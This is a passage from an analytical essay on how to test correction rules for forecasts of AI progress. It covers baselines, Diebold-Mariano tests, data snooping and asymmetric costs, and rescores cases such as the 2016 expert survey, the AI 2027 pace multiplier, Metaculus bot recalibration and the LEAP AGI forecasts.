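Comparing corrected forecasts with the originals shows whether the correction helps, but the corrected forecasts may not be worth using, because both versions might be worse than a simple formula. A tester should therefore add at least two more baselines: a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest known value, and a trend forecast, which continues the recent rate of change.

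A forecast of no change was easy to beat on the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. Even if it had used the scores already reported for o3, its average squared error would have been about 1,220, eight times that of the survey's medians. A trend is harder to beat, and the forecast it gives depends on its form. OSWorld's best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year. Continuing that rise for another year gives 43% in a straight line and 54% in logits. The respondents' forecast of 60% was closer than either to the result of 72.6%.

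Individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament beat neither baseline, so a rule that improved their forecasts might only have brought them closer to the accuracy of a trend line. If the trend is still more accurate than the corrected forecasts, it is better to use the trend, or an average of the two.

A weak baseline can make almost any forecast look good. Members of the public in the same study scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so beating them would be poor evidence that a correction works.

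The baseline also has to use only what people knew on the forecast date. ForecastBench, introduced in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), takes some of its questions from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, while the benchmark scores them against the price on the due date. On 3,175 resolved questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Ten days of news therefore improved the score by 0.008, more than a third of the 0.02 that a good correction might gain. A tester who compares a corrected forecast with a later market price could miss much of a real improvement.

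ForecastBench shows that a forecaster can improve a lot and still score below the market baseline. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

### Testing the difference between two forecasts

Each test question has a score for the original forecast and a score for the corrected one. Subtracting the second from the first gives a paired difference $d_i$, which is positive when the correction helped, for scores where lower is better. Pairing removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The Diebold-Mariano test, which two economists published in 1995, divides the average difference by its standard error:

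$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / n}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. The sum stops at $h-1$, where $h$ is the forecast horizon in steps, because forecasts whose periods overlap are affected by some of the same unexpected events. In a large sample, a value of the statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level.

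For the AI Digest survey, the paired differences in squared error are −281 for SWE-bench Verified, +78 for Cybench, +94 for OSWorld and −60 for FrontierMath. Their average is −42 and their standard error is 87, assuming they are independent, so the test statistic is about −0.5. The correction made these four forecasts worse on average, but this isn't enough evidence to conclude that it would usually do so.

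The formula can also break down in small samples. Suppose forecasters make a one-year forecast every six months, so that neighbouring forecasts overlap and $h = 2$. If six paired differences are 3, −1, 3, −1, 3 and −1, the variance is 4 and the covariance between neighbours is −3.3, so $\hat V$ is −2.7, which has no real square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that negative estimates are frequent for forecasts several steps ahead. One solution they examine is to use a variance estimate that can't go negative. If questions form clusters, the tester can also average the differences within each cluster and then compare the cluster averages.

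A single non-significant result doesn't mean that two forecasters are equally good. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly Metaculus contests between professional forecasters and bots. The professionals led in all four, by 8.9 to 20.0 points. The p-value was 0.079 in late 2024, and 0.036, 0.001 and 0.00001 in the other three quarters. A correction rule needs repeated testing too, preferably on questions that depend on different events.

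### Choosing the best of many rules

Testers usually try more than one rule. With 20 useless rules whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 64%. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares this to a stock-market newsletter scam. The sender predicts a rise to half of the readers and a fall to the other half, then repeats this with only the readers who received the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 10,240 readers, ten will receive ten correct predictions in a row.

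White's reality check tests the hypothesis that even the best rule is no better than the baseline. Applied to correction rules, it works as follows:

1. List every rule anyone tried, including the discarded ones, and compute its average paired difference from the baseline on the test questions.
2. Resample the test questions at random, by whole clusters, and use the same resample for every rule.
3. For each rule, subtract its original average from its resampled average, and keep the largest result.
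4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of resamples in which that largest result is at least as big as the best rule's original average.

Subtracting the original averages simulates the case where no rule has any advantage. Using the same resample for every rule preserves the correlation between them, so the threshold for an improvement rises a lot after adding ten very different rules but barely after adding ten nearly identical shifts. Like any bootstrap over clusters, the method fails when there are only one or two clusters.

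Another defence is to hold back a final set of questions. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes automated searches for ways to combine economic forecasts, followed by a test on data that the searches had not used. It reports errors relative to those of a simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement. Two searches produced rules that did well on the search data, but only one of the rules did well on the new data. That rule, which included a bias correction, scored 0.811, compared with 0.980 and 0.990 for versions without the correction. The other, a blend, scored 1.089, worse than the 1.005 and 1.020 of simpler versions.

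In an analysis of ForecastBench, Dominus tested many forecasters, instead of many rules, against the market price. The analysis covered the 527 forecasters with answers to at least 50 market questions that had resolved by August 11, 2026. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among all findings. After that adjustment, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

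Without the adjustment, two forecasters appeared to beat the market price: an AI system called Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus sets aside the 437 forecasters who were clearly worse than the market in the unadjusted test, which leaves 90. If none of those had a real advantage, about 2.2 on average would appear to beat the price by chance.

Dominus still considers it fair to read those two p-values without adjustment, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had been the human comparison since 2024, than for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi because it ranked above the superforecasters on the leaderboard's market questions, so the choice depended on much the same results as the test. Similarly, a tester can't treat a correction rule as chosen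 in advance if it became known by doing well on the questions now used to test it.

White's method would be hard to apply to this leaderboard because the forecasters answered different questions. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions from one round, while AI systems had up to 3,076 from other rounds. Correction rules don't have this problem because a tester can apply every rule to the same forecasts.

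### When forecasting too late costs more

For some decisions, expecting AI to arrive too late is worse than expecting it too early. Someone preparing a safeguard might lose far more from each year that it is late than from each year that it sits unused. Let $a$ be the cost of each year late, $b$ the cost of each year early, and $F$ the forecast distribution of the arrival date. The expected cost is lowest if the safeguard is ready at the date $t$ for which

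$$F(t) = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If being late is four times as bad as being early, the best date is the 20th percentile of the distribution. The log-logistic curve fitted to the 2016 survey's milestone on generating video has a median of 10 years and a 20th percentile of 6.5 years.

Judging a correction rule by those costs would be misleading. Suppose the curve is exactly right. Rescaling time with $k = 1.55$ moves the median to 6.5 years, which lowers the expected cost by 27% for a planner who prepares for the median. The rule would score better in the backtest even though there is no bias to correct. For a planner with the opposite costs, who loses four times as much from each year early as from each year late, the same rule raises the expected cost by 52%.

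Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, argues for separating the forecaster's job from the decision maker's. In the simplest weather example, protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$, so it is worth buying when the probability of bad weather exceeds $C/L$. Forecasters who issue a plain warning above a threshold they chose are in effect deciding for everyone, and some users would do better by always or never buying protection than by following the warnings.

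Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and prevents a $10 million loss, so it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 10%. Doubling the odds of a 6% forecast raises it to 11.3%, and the user buys. On average, the purchase wastes $0.4 million if 6% was right and saves $0.13 million if 11.3% was right. The same correction raises a 30% forecast to 46%, which might improve the Brier score much more, but this user would have bought the safeguard anyway.

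Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes between whether a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, whether it matches what happens, and whether it benefits the people who use it. Deliberately moving a forecast earlier may benefit one group of users more, but the forecast then no longer matches the forecaster's belief, and its accuracy is harder to check. It can also count the same concern twice if the planner then adds a safety margin.

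There are still reasons to allow for errors in one direction being worse than errors in the other. Published forecasts may already reflect this difference. Eva and Winkler mention economic research in which forecasts that look biased are the best choice for forecasters who lose more from errors in one direction. An AI forecaster who fears sounding alarmist might likewise lean towards later dates. Removing that lean would improve accuracy but wouldn't correct a mistaken belief. Some users also receive a single date with no distribution, so they can't choose their own percentile. A cautious date may serve them better than the median, provided the publisher labels it as a planning date.

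Where a full distribution is available, keeping the two jobs separate is better, because each planner can read off the date that suits their costs. A tester who cares most about early arrival can still use a proper score that gives more weight to near deadlines. In the CRPS, the squared error at each deadline $z$ can have a fixed weight $w(z)$:

$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

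With $w(z) = 2$ for deadlines within five years and 1 for later ones, errors about the near future count double. Forecasters still get the best expected score by giving their true probabilities, because doing so minimizes the expected value of each squared error in the sum. The tester has to set the weights, like the rule, before seeing the outcomes.

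## Tests of correction rules so far

Very few people have tested a correction rule on AI forecasts and published the score. Two small trials, the 2022 MATH shift and the average-error correction of four 2025 benchmarks, both made forecasts worse on average. The other attempts concern a survey of AI researchers, the AI 2027 scenario, forecasting bots and the predictions of company leaders. Of these, only the work on the survey has published scores for forecasts of AI progress with and without a correction.

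### The 2016 survey with its dates moved

Levermore judged whether AI had met each of 32 milestones from the 2016 ESPAI by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it within a year, so Levermore subtracted a year and used the forecast probabilities for 5.5 years. The forecasts implied that AI would meet about nine milestones. Levermore counted ten, but thought the true number could be between 7 and 15.

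Levermore then rescaled every waiting time, making it 1.2 or 1.5 times longer or shorter. All four changes worsened the original forecasts' Brier score of 0.21. Levermore scored every milestone at a common date, so early arrivals couldn't create an apparent bias, and moved the dates in both directions, so hindsight did not determine the direction of the correction. But the test had no separate training questions, and one person who knew the forecasts judged all the outcomes.

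Published copies of the study give different scores. The first version of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, dated March 1, 2023, gives 0.19 for the original forecasts. It gives 0.26 and 0.27 for forecasts moved earlier or later by a factor of 1.5, but its summary and main text differ on which score belongs to the later dates. On March 3, Levermore changed two judgments after a reader who was scoring the same survey questioned them. The strategy game StarCraft went from met to not met because an AI had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the very best. Explaining moves in a game went from not met to met after ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble. The number of milestones met stayed at ten, but the forecasts had given StarCraft about an even chance and the explanations only about 10%, so the score worsened to 0.21.

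The corrected copies give a score of 0.29 for dates 1.5 times sooner, and both 0.26 and 0.27 for dates 1.5 times later. These scores can be checked using Levermore's table of median forecasts. The table below shows the scores recomputed with Levermore's method, which rounds each probability down to the nearest one in the survey (10%, 50% or 90%), and with linear interpolation between those points.

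| Waiting times | First version | Corrected version | Recomputed, rounded | Recomputed, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As stated | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The right figure for the later dates is therefore 0.27, and the 0.26 in the corrected summary is left over from the first version. The 0.29 for the sooner dates doesn't follow from the published medians, which give 0.25.

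Rounding also exaggerates the harm from later dates. Making the waits 1.5 times longer gives 19 milestones a probability below 10%, and the published score of 0.27 can be reproduced only by rounding all of these to 0%. AI had already met five of them, so those five get the worst possible score. With straight-line interpolation instead of rounding, every version from 1.5 times longer to 1.2 times shorter scores 0.22 or 0.23. Making the waits 1.5 times shorter worsens the score by 0.03, which is less than the standard error of 0.035 even if the 32 milestones were independent. Making them 1.5 times longer worsens it by 0.015, with a standard error of 0.03. The test gives no reason to correct the survey, but it can't rule out a correction by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

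The near-perfect total also results from opposite errors cancelling out. Ten of the milestones are games or physical tasks, such as folding laundry. The straight-line forecasts implied that AI would meet 4.1 of these, but it met only one, winning at poker. They implied that it would meet 5.1 of the other 22, and it met nine, mostly tasks involving language, code or images. Levermore noticed the same pattern. A separate factor for each group would have fitted better, but nobody could have known in 2016 how to divide the milestones.

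### Readers' objections

One reader objected that Levermore had scored what labs had done, while the survey asked what they could do. The respondents expected AI to beat people at the game Angry Birds within about four years, and Levermore suspected that it hadn't happened because no lab had seriously tried. Levermore guessed there was a 40–50% chance that labs would have met two of four such milestones if they had tried. If they had met the ones for Angry Birds and for learning Atari games in 20 minutes, the straight-line scores would be 0.20 for the stated dates, 0.20 for dates 1.5 times sooner and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times later, which would almost eliminate the case against expecting faster progress.

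The choice of baseline matters too. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, a figure one reader attributed to random guessing until Levermore corrected it. Levermore compared the forecasts with a random reassignment of them among the milestones, which scored 0.31. That draw was unlucky, since the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27. Giving every milestone the survey's average probability, 29%, is a tougher baseline. It scores 0.22, the same as the straight-line forecasts, so the respondents' views on individual milestones did not measurably improve the score.

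Other disputes mattered less. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore tried counting the high-school essay milestone as met, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed good enough. This raised the original forecasts' score to 0.24, while forecasts with dates 1.5 times sooner and 1.5 times later both scored 0.29, so the ranking did not change.

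The reader who had prompted the corrections raised the most worrying objection. The 2022 edition of the survey asked about many of the same milestones, and its respondents put several of them about five years away. ChatGPT met some of these within months, and AI had already met at least one. The reader concluded that the 2016 respondents had probably been lucky. Levermore defended some of the new medians but agreed that the 2022 respondents seemed poorly informed about recent progress. A tester who had left researchers' forecasts uncorrected because of the 2016 result would have kept these errors.

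Levermore expected to update the scores a year later, but the published copies still stop at February 2023. Scoring in December 2026, with the same one-year allowance, would use the forecasts for 9.3 years ahead. With straight-line interpolation, these imply 17 milestones met with the forecasts as stated, 23 with the waits divided by 1.5, and 11 with the waits multiplied by 1.5. The count is probably well above 11, because Levermore already thought in 2023 that GPT-4 met the essay milestone. Choosing between 17 and 23 would require judging each of the other milestones again.

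The survey also asked for the probability of each milestone within ten years, but Levermore left those answers out because the ten years were not yet up. They ended around August 2026, so a tester can now score those answers without fitting a curve. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that participants answered random subsets of the questions, so the ten-year answers come partly from different people than the answers Levermore used.

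### The pace multiplier for AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their method as writing a detailed scenario, waiting, checking how fast events are following it, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of the scenario. The last step is a correction rule with one parameter, and their February 2026 estimate of that parameter depended on how they averaged.

Seven of their 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gave a faster pace than averaging by category. They preferred the category method, which gave roughly 65%, because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. That reason is sensible, but the choice of method greatly affects the corrected dates. An event that the scenario dates to April 2027, two years after publication, moves to August 2027 at 84%,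 the median of the individual predictions, and to September 2028 at 58%, the lowest of the category averages.

The individual paces were also uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model behind AI 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve originally published with the scenario. A separate review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That is five months of predicted progress in six months, or about 0.83 times the predicted pace.

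By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. They had also dropped some predictions from the list: the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power. They left out the computing budget of China's leading company for lack of data. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't only reflect a change in AI progress.

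Whether the February correction helped depends on the true pace. Suppose the scenario dates an event $T$ months after publication and the actual pace is $P$, so the event happens after $T/P$ months. A correction with multiplier $m$ predicts $T/m$ months. The corrected and uncorrected dates are equally wrong when

$$P = \frac{2m}{1+m}.$$

For $m = 0.65$, the correction helps if AI progress runs at less than 79% of the scenario's pace and hurts if it runs faster. The August estimate of 70–90% spans that threshold.

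By autumn, the correction looked harmful on two important measures, including revenue. The scenario forecast that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, which Todd compares with Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. Slowing the scenario to 65% of its pace would make September 2026 look like its March 2026. Interpolating between the scenario's figures for late 2025 ($18 billion) and September 2026 ($38 billion) gives a corrected forecast of about $23 billion, which is much further from the actual figure.

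The second measure is how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from a METR report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The scenario reaches that level around April 2027, five months later. The February correction would have moved this to May 2028, making the forecast 18 months too late instead of five. The 1.7 is an estimate for a single company, and METR's own range for the total speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. But less than three months earlier, the forecasters' model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, even with the settings of the forecaster who expected the fastest progress.

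The forecasters gave the rule little weight. In August, Kokotajlo calculated that a 75% pace would bring the automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than its human programmers, in mid-2027, but moved the final forecast only one month earlier because of it. The rule had done better in February. At 65% of the scenario's pace, and with an adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff, it put the start of the scenario's rapid advance at about mid-2028, while Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that this median had moved to mid-2028 by April.

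A pace below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters were biased. Todd points out that AI 2027 describes the most likely course of events, and for waiting times the most likely date usually comes before the median. The log-logistic curve for the 2016 milestone on generating video has its median at 10 years but its peak at 8.1. A scenario written around the peak would appear to run at 81% of its predicted pace if the event arrived at the median. The authors' medians already allow for this, so applying the multiplier to them would correct for an error the authors hadn't made.

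### Recalibrating forecasting bots

Metaculus has tested a correction rule on forecasts by AI systems, using questions about many subjects, not only AI. The rule, logistic recalibration, fits a slope and a shift on the logit scale, as medical researchers do. Machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling. Metaculus reports that, on forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, the rule improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both).

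In its summary of these results, Metaculus does not state whether it fitted the rule on one set of questions and scored it on another. If it used the same questions for both, some improvement was guaranteed. Fitting two parameters to forecasts that are already calibrated lowers their Brier score on those questions by roughly

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{n},$$

where 0.2 is a typical Brier score and $n$ is the effective number of questions. With 100 questions that is 0.004. A gain of 0.016 could come entirely from this effect only if there were about 25 effective questions, so at least part of it is probably real, unless Metaculus fitted each bot separately on a small set. The p-values are harder to interpret. Many bots answered the same questions, and counting each bot as separate evidence would make the p-values too small.

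Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI progress. It may come mostly from offsetting the bots' hedging, and it is no reason to think human forecasts of AI should be higher.

Another simple correction is to cap forecasts at fixed upper and lower limits. Among prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, those who capped their forecasts scored higher (correlation 0.48, p = 0.005). But Metaculus compared many practices in the same survey of 39 bot makers, so this correlation could be due to chance, and people who cap forecasts may be more careful in other ways. To show that capping helps, a tester would have to score the same forecasts with and without the caps.

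Metaculus also found an improvement that disappeared on new questions. It used an automated search to find a better prompt for GPT-4.1, judging each candidate by how closely its forecasts matched the human crowd's. The winning prompt beat the original on that measure, but on about 350 live questions in autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original.

The best-known claim based on recalibration also did not hold up. In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested a forecasting bot on 177 resolved Metaculus questions. Its Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952, but recalibration improved it to 0.0934, better than the crowd's. Danny Halawi then tested the bot on a different set of questions and did not get the same result. Critics also noted that Phan and colleagues had recalibrated the bot but not the crowd. The bot's searches may have returned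 pages written after the forecast date, because Google's dates for pages are unreliable.

The bot's lead of 0.0018 over the crowd was too small to be good evidence that the bot was better. If score differences between the two had a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, the standard error over 177 questions would be 0.011, about six times the lead. To show that the recalibration itself helped, the tester would need to fit the slope and shift on earlier questions, apply them to both the bot's and the crowd's forecasts on later questions, and compare the scores.

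This criticism is about the evidence available in 2024, and bots have since improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems, including Cassi, have probably caught up. Cassi combines forecasts from several models, and another language model analyses their reasoning before giving a final answer. Cassi's result doesn't isolate the effect of any correction, because its makers also improved its searches and the rest of the system.

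### Company leaders' "six months"

Todd's comparison of forecasts with recent AI progress suggests that when the heads of AI companies say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. Todd says that anyone who had assumed this over the previous 18 months would have "done pretty well". But Todd chose the range after seeing what had happened in that period, so the result describes the period rather than testing the rule. A range chosen that way will nearly always fit, especially if it is a year wide.

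The rule also doesn't make clear how to correct forecasts of other lengths. For a six-month forecast, "six to 18" could mean adding up to 12 months or multiplying the wait by up to three. For a two-year forecast, adding gives two to three years and multiplying gives two to six. The difference matters for the longer predictions that leaders make. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that AI would write most of the code for some of the company's projects within 12 to 18 months. Multiplying by up to three would extend his deadline to as much as four and a half years, which would make the rule very hard to prove wrong.

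A proper score can show whether a wide range improves a forecast, provided the correction rule gives a full distribution. Suppose a leader forecasts six months and the rule spreads the probability evenly between 6 and 18 months. If the event happens after 12 months, the rule's CRPS is 1 month and the leader's is 6. If it happens on time, the leader's forecast scores 0 and the rule scores 4. The rule scores better whenever the event takes longer than about 8.2 months. A rule can pass this test easily if leaders are usually even slightly late, so a simple forecast of 12 months should be a baseline too.

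The test also needs a list of predictions chosen without regard to their outcomes. *2025 in AI predictions* is a start, because it records dated public statements and grades each one as true or false. Those grades aren't enough to test Todd's rule, because an event that came two months late and one that never came would both be graded false. The tester would have to record when each event happened and keep in the sample any that hadn't happened yet. Someone other than the tester should decide in advance whose statements count. Leaders repeat themselves in interviews, so the same prediction made five times should count as one piece of evidence.

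Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 could be one of the first test cases for Todd's rule. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts its probability at about 6%. Adding up to a year would extend the deadline to as late as early 2028, while tripling the wait from 2025 would extend it to around 2031. Todd published the rule on October 24, 2026, so a fair test would use only predictions made after that date. If someone made a six-month prediction the next day, the tripled period of 18 months would end in April 2028.

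## Whether a tested rule applies to open forecasts

Most resolved AI questions concern benchmarks one to three years ahead, but the forecasts people most want to correct are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which may be decades away. In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

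Suppose a backtest on benchmark questions supported dividing forecasters' waiting times by 1.5. Applying that rule to the panel's AGI forecast would move the median from 2050 to 2042. This step needs four assumptions:

1. The people who made the AGI forecast still make the errors that the rule corrects.
2. The cause of those errors affects distant forecasts in proportion.
3. Forecasts of general AI go wrong in the same way as forecasts of benchmarks.
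4. AI progress keeps the pace it had when the tester fitted the rule.

The AI Futures Project drew a similar inference from the 2025 AI Digest survey. The respondents had been about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. The project wrote that this would "naively" suggest AI is roughly on track for 2030. The inference takes the finding that one-year benchmark forecasts needed no correction and applies it to a five-year forecast of general AI, so it depends on the same assumptions.

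### Forecasters who learn from their misses

Some forecasters correct their own bias before anyone applies a rule. A participant in the 2022 tournament cited the Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH as a warning against underestimating progress again, and Todd reports having fixed two known mistakes by the end of 2025. A shift helps only if it is less than twice the remaining bias, so correcting for the full past bias does more harm than good once forecasters have removed over half of it. The Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH shrank by 87% in a year, from 1.94 logits to 0.25, although luck may explain part of that.

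A rule fitted in 2025 could now overcorrect some panellists and undercorrect others, because forecasters don't all learn at the same rate. The LEAP experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026 gave higher ratings on average the second time. But 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a point. The average rise may also reflect news about AI more than learning from past errors.

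Correcting for the last error can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had been too high on most benchmarks. In January 2026, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. A rule fitted to Cotra's 2025 benchmark errors would have lowered the forecast.

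Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous record holder. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised the forecast for the end of the year to over 100 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra's original forecast was therefore probably too low, but it is uncertain by how much.

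### A wrong rate or a sudden jump

Suppose forecasters expect a milestone in $T$ years. If AI advances $k$ times as fast as they assume, the milestone arrives in $T/k$ years, and the same $k$ corrects forecasts at every horizon. If they have the rate right but miss a single jump worth $J$ years of progress, it arrives in $T - J$ years. A jump worth half a year halves the wait for a milestone one year away, so a tester would fit $k = 2$. That rule would cut the LEAP panel's 24-year wait for AGI to 12 years, but the jump would shorten it only to 23.5.

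Past forecasts have both missed jumps and misjudged the rate of progress. Minerva's 50% on MATH was a jump, while Todd got the rate wrong by habitually forecasting halfway between an old trend and a new one. If jumps keep happening and forecasters keep leaving them out, their forecast rate will also be wrong.

Prieto's finding that scores didn't change with the horizon gives little support for using one rule at all horizons. The comparison was mainly between questions less than a year from resolution and questions about two years away. The 95% interval for the slope was −0.002 to 0.002, with no unit given, but the scores varied so much that 69 questions could give an interval this narrow only if the horizon was in days. An extra year could then change the log score by up to 0.73 in either direction. The average score was 0.70, and spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scores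 zero. Prieto's data therefore can't rule out that forecasts one year further ahead are no better than an even spread.

If one attitude, such as scepticism about new technology, caused both short-range errors and long-range beliefs, accurate and inaccurate participants in the 2022 tournament should have held different long-range beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Epoch AI found much the same in the 2025 AI Digest survey, where respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

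These results help little in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. They are even weaker evidence about correction rules, which depend on the direction of an error as well as its size. The tournament's accuracy scores covered climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

A better test would compare each participant's signed errors on AI benchmarks with the date that person forecast for general AI. The two appear related in the published figures. Superforecasters gave the benchmark outcomes lower probabilities than the domain experts did, and they gave a 1% chance, against the experts' 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. People therefore seem to base both short-range and long-range forecasts on a general view of how fast AI is moving. That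 is some reason to correct long-range forecasts in the same direction as short-range ones, but it doesn't justify a correction of any particular size.

### From benchmarks to general AI

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away.

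The LEAP forecasts contain a similar gap. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but didn't expect AGI until 2050. If forecasters' errors on benchmark questions justify dividing only the first four years by 1.5, the AGI date moves from 2050 to about 2049. If they justify dividing all 24 years, it moves to 2042. Results on benchmark questions can't show which correction is right, because the two differ only in how they treat the years after models do well on benchmarks.

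In August 2026, Cotra was wary of applying the correction to open forecasts. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten tasks from the January forecasts and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. Progress was well ahead in mathematics, where several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but an AI that could organise a 100-guest wedding still seemed far off.

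In January Cotra had given small probabilities to more extreme outcomes, such as 10% for nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. Cotra did not think the faster milestones were necessarily a reason to raise these probabilities "mechanically". Cotra had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Several people whose views Cotra respected had also said the January probabilities were probably somewhat too high.

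The date of general AI may also depend on politics and economics, for example if a conflict over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters with good records on AI earned them largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that this method fails for politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. For example, Kokotajlo expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. Similarly, AI 2027 had China centralising its AI labs by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

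These are examples from one forecaster and his colleagues, picked by someone who already knew the outcomes, so they can't be used to measure a bias. But in every miss Nardo lists, the forecast predicted more change than occurred, while forecasts of benchmarks usually predict too little. Raising all forecasts of AI-driven change would have made these worse. The LEAP question on AGI falls between the two kinds of question, because its answer depends on prices, commercial release and the panel's opinions as well as on what AI can do.

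### When the pace changes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links an earlier acceleration to the first reasoning models in 2024. A rule fitted before such a change corrects the errors that forecasters made at the old pace.

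If AI has sped up, forecasts that assumed the old pace are even further off and need a larger correction, so a speedup is not a reason to drop the rule. Suppose the LEAP experts assumed that the old pace would continue when they forecast a 24-year wait, until 2050. If all the progress that matters for AGI now runs twice as fast and keeps doing so, the wait becomes 12 years and the forecast moves to 2038.

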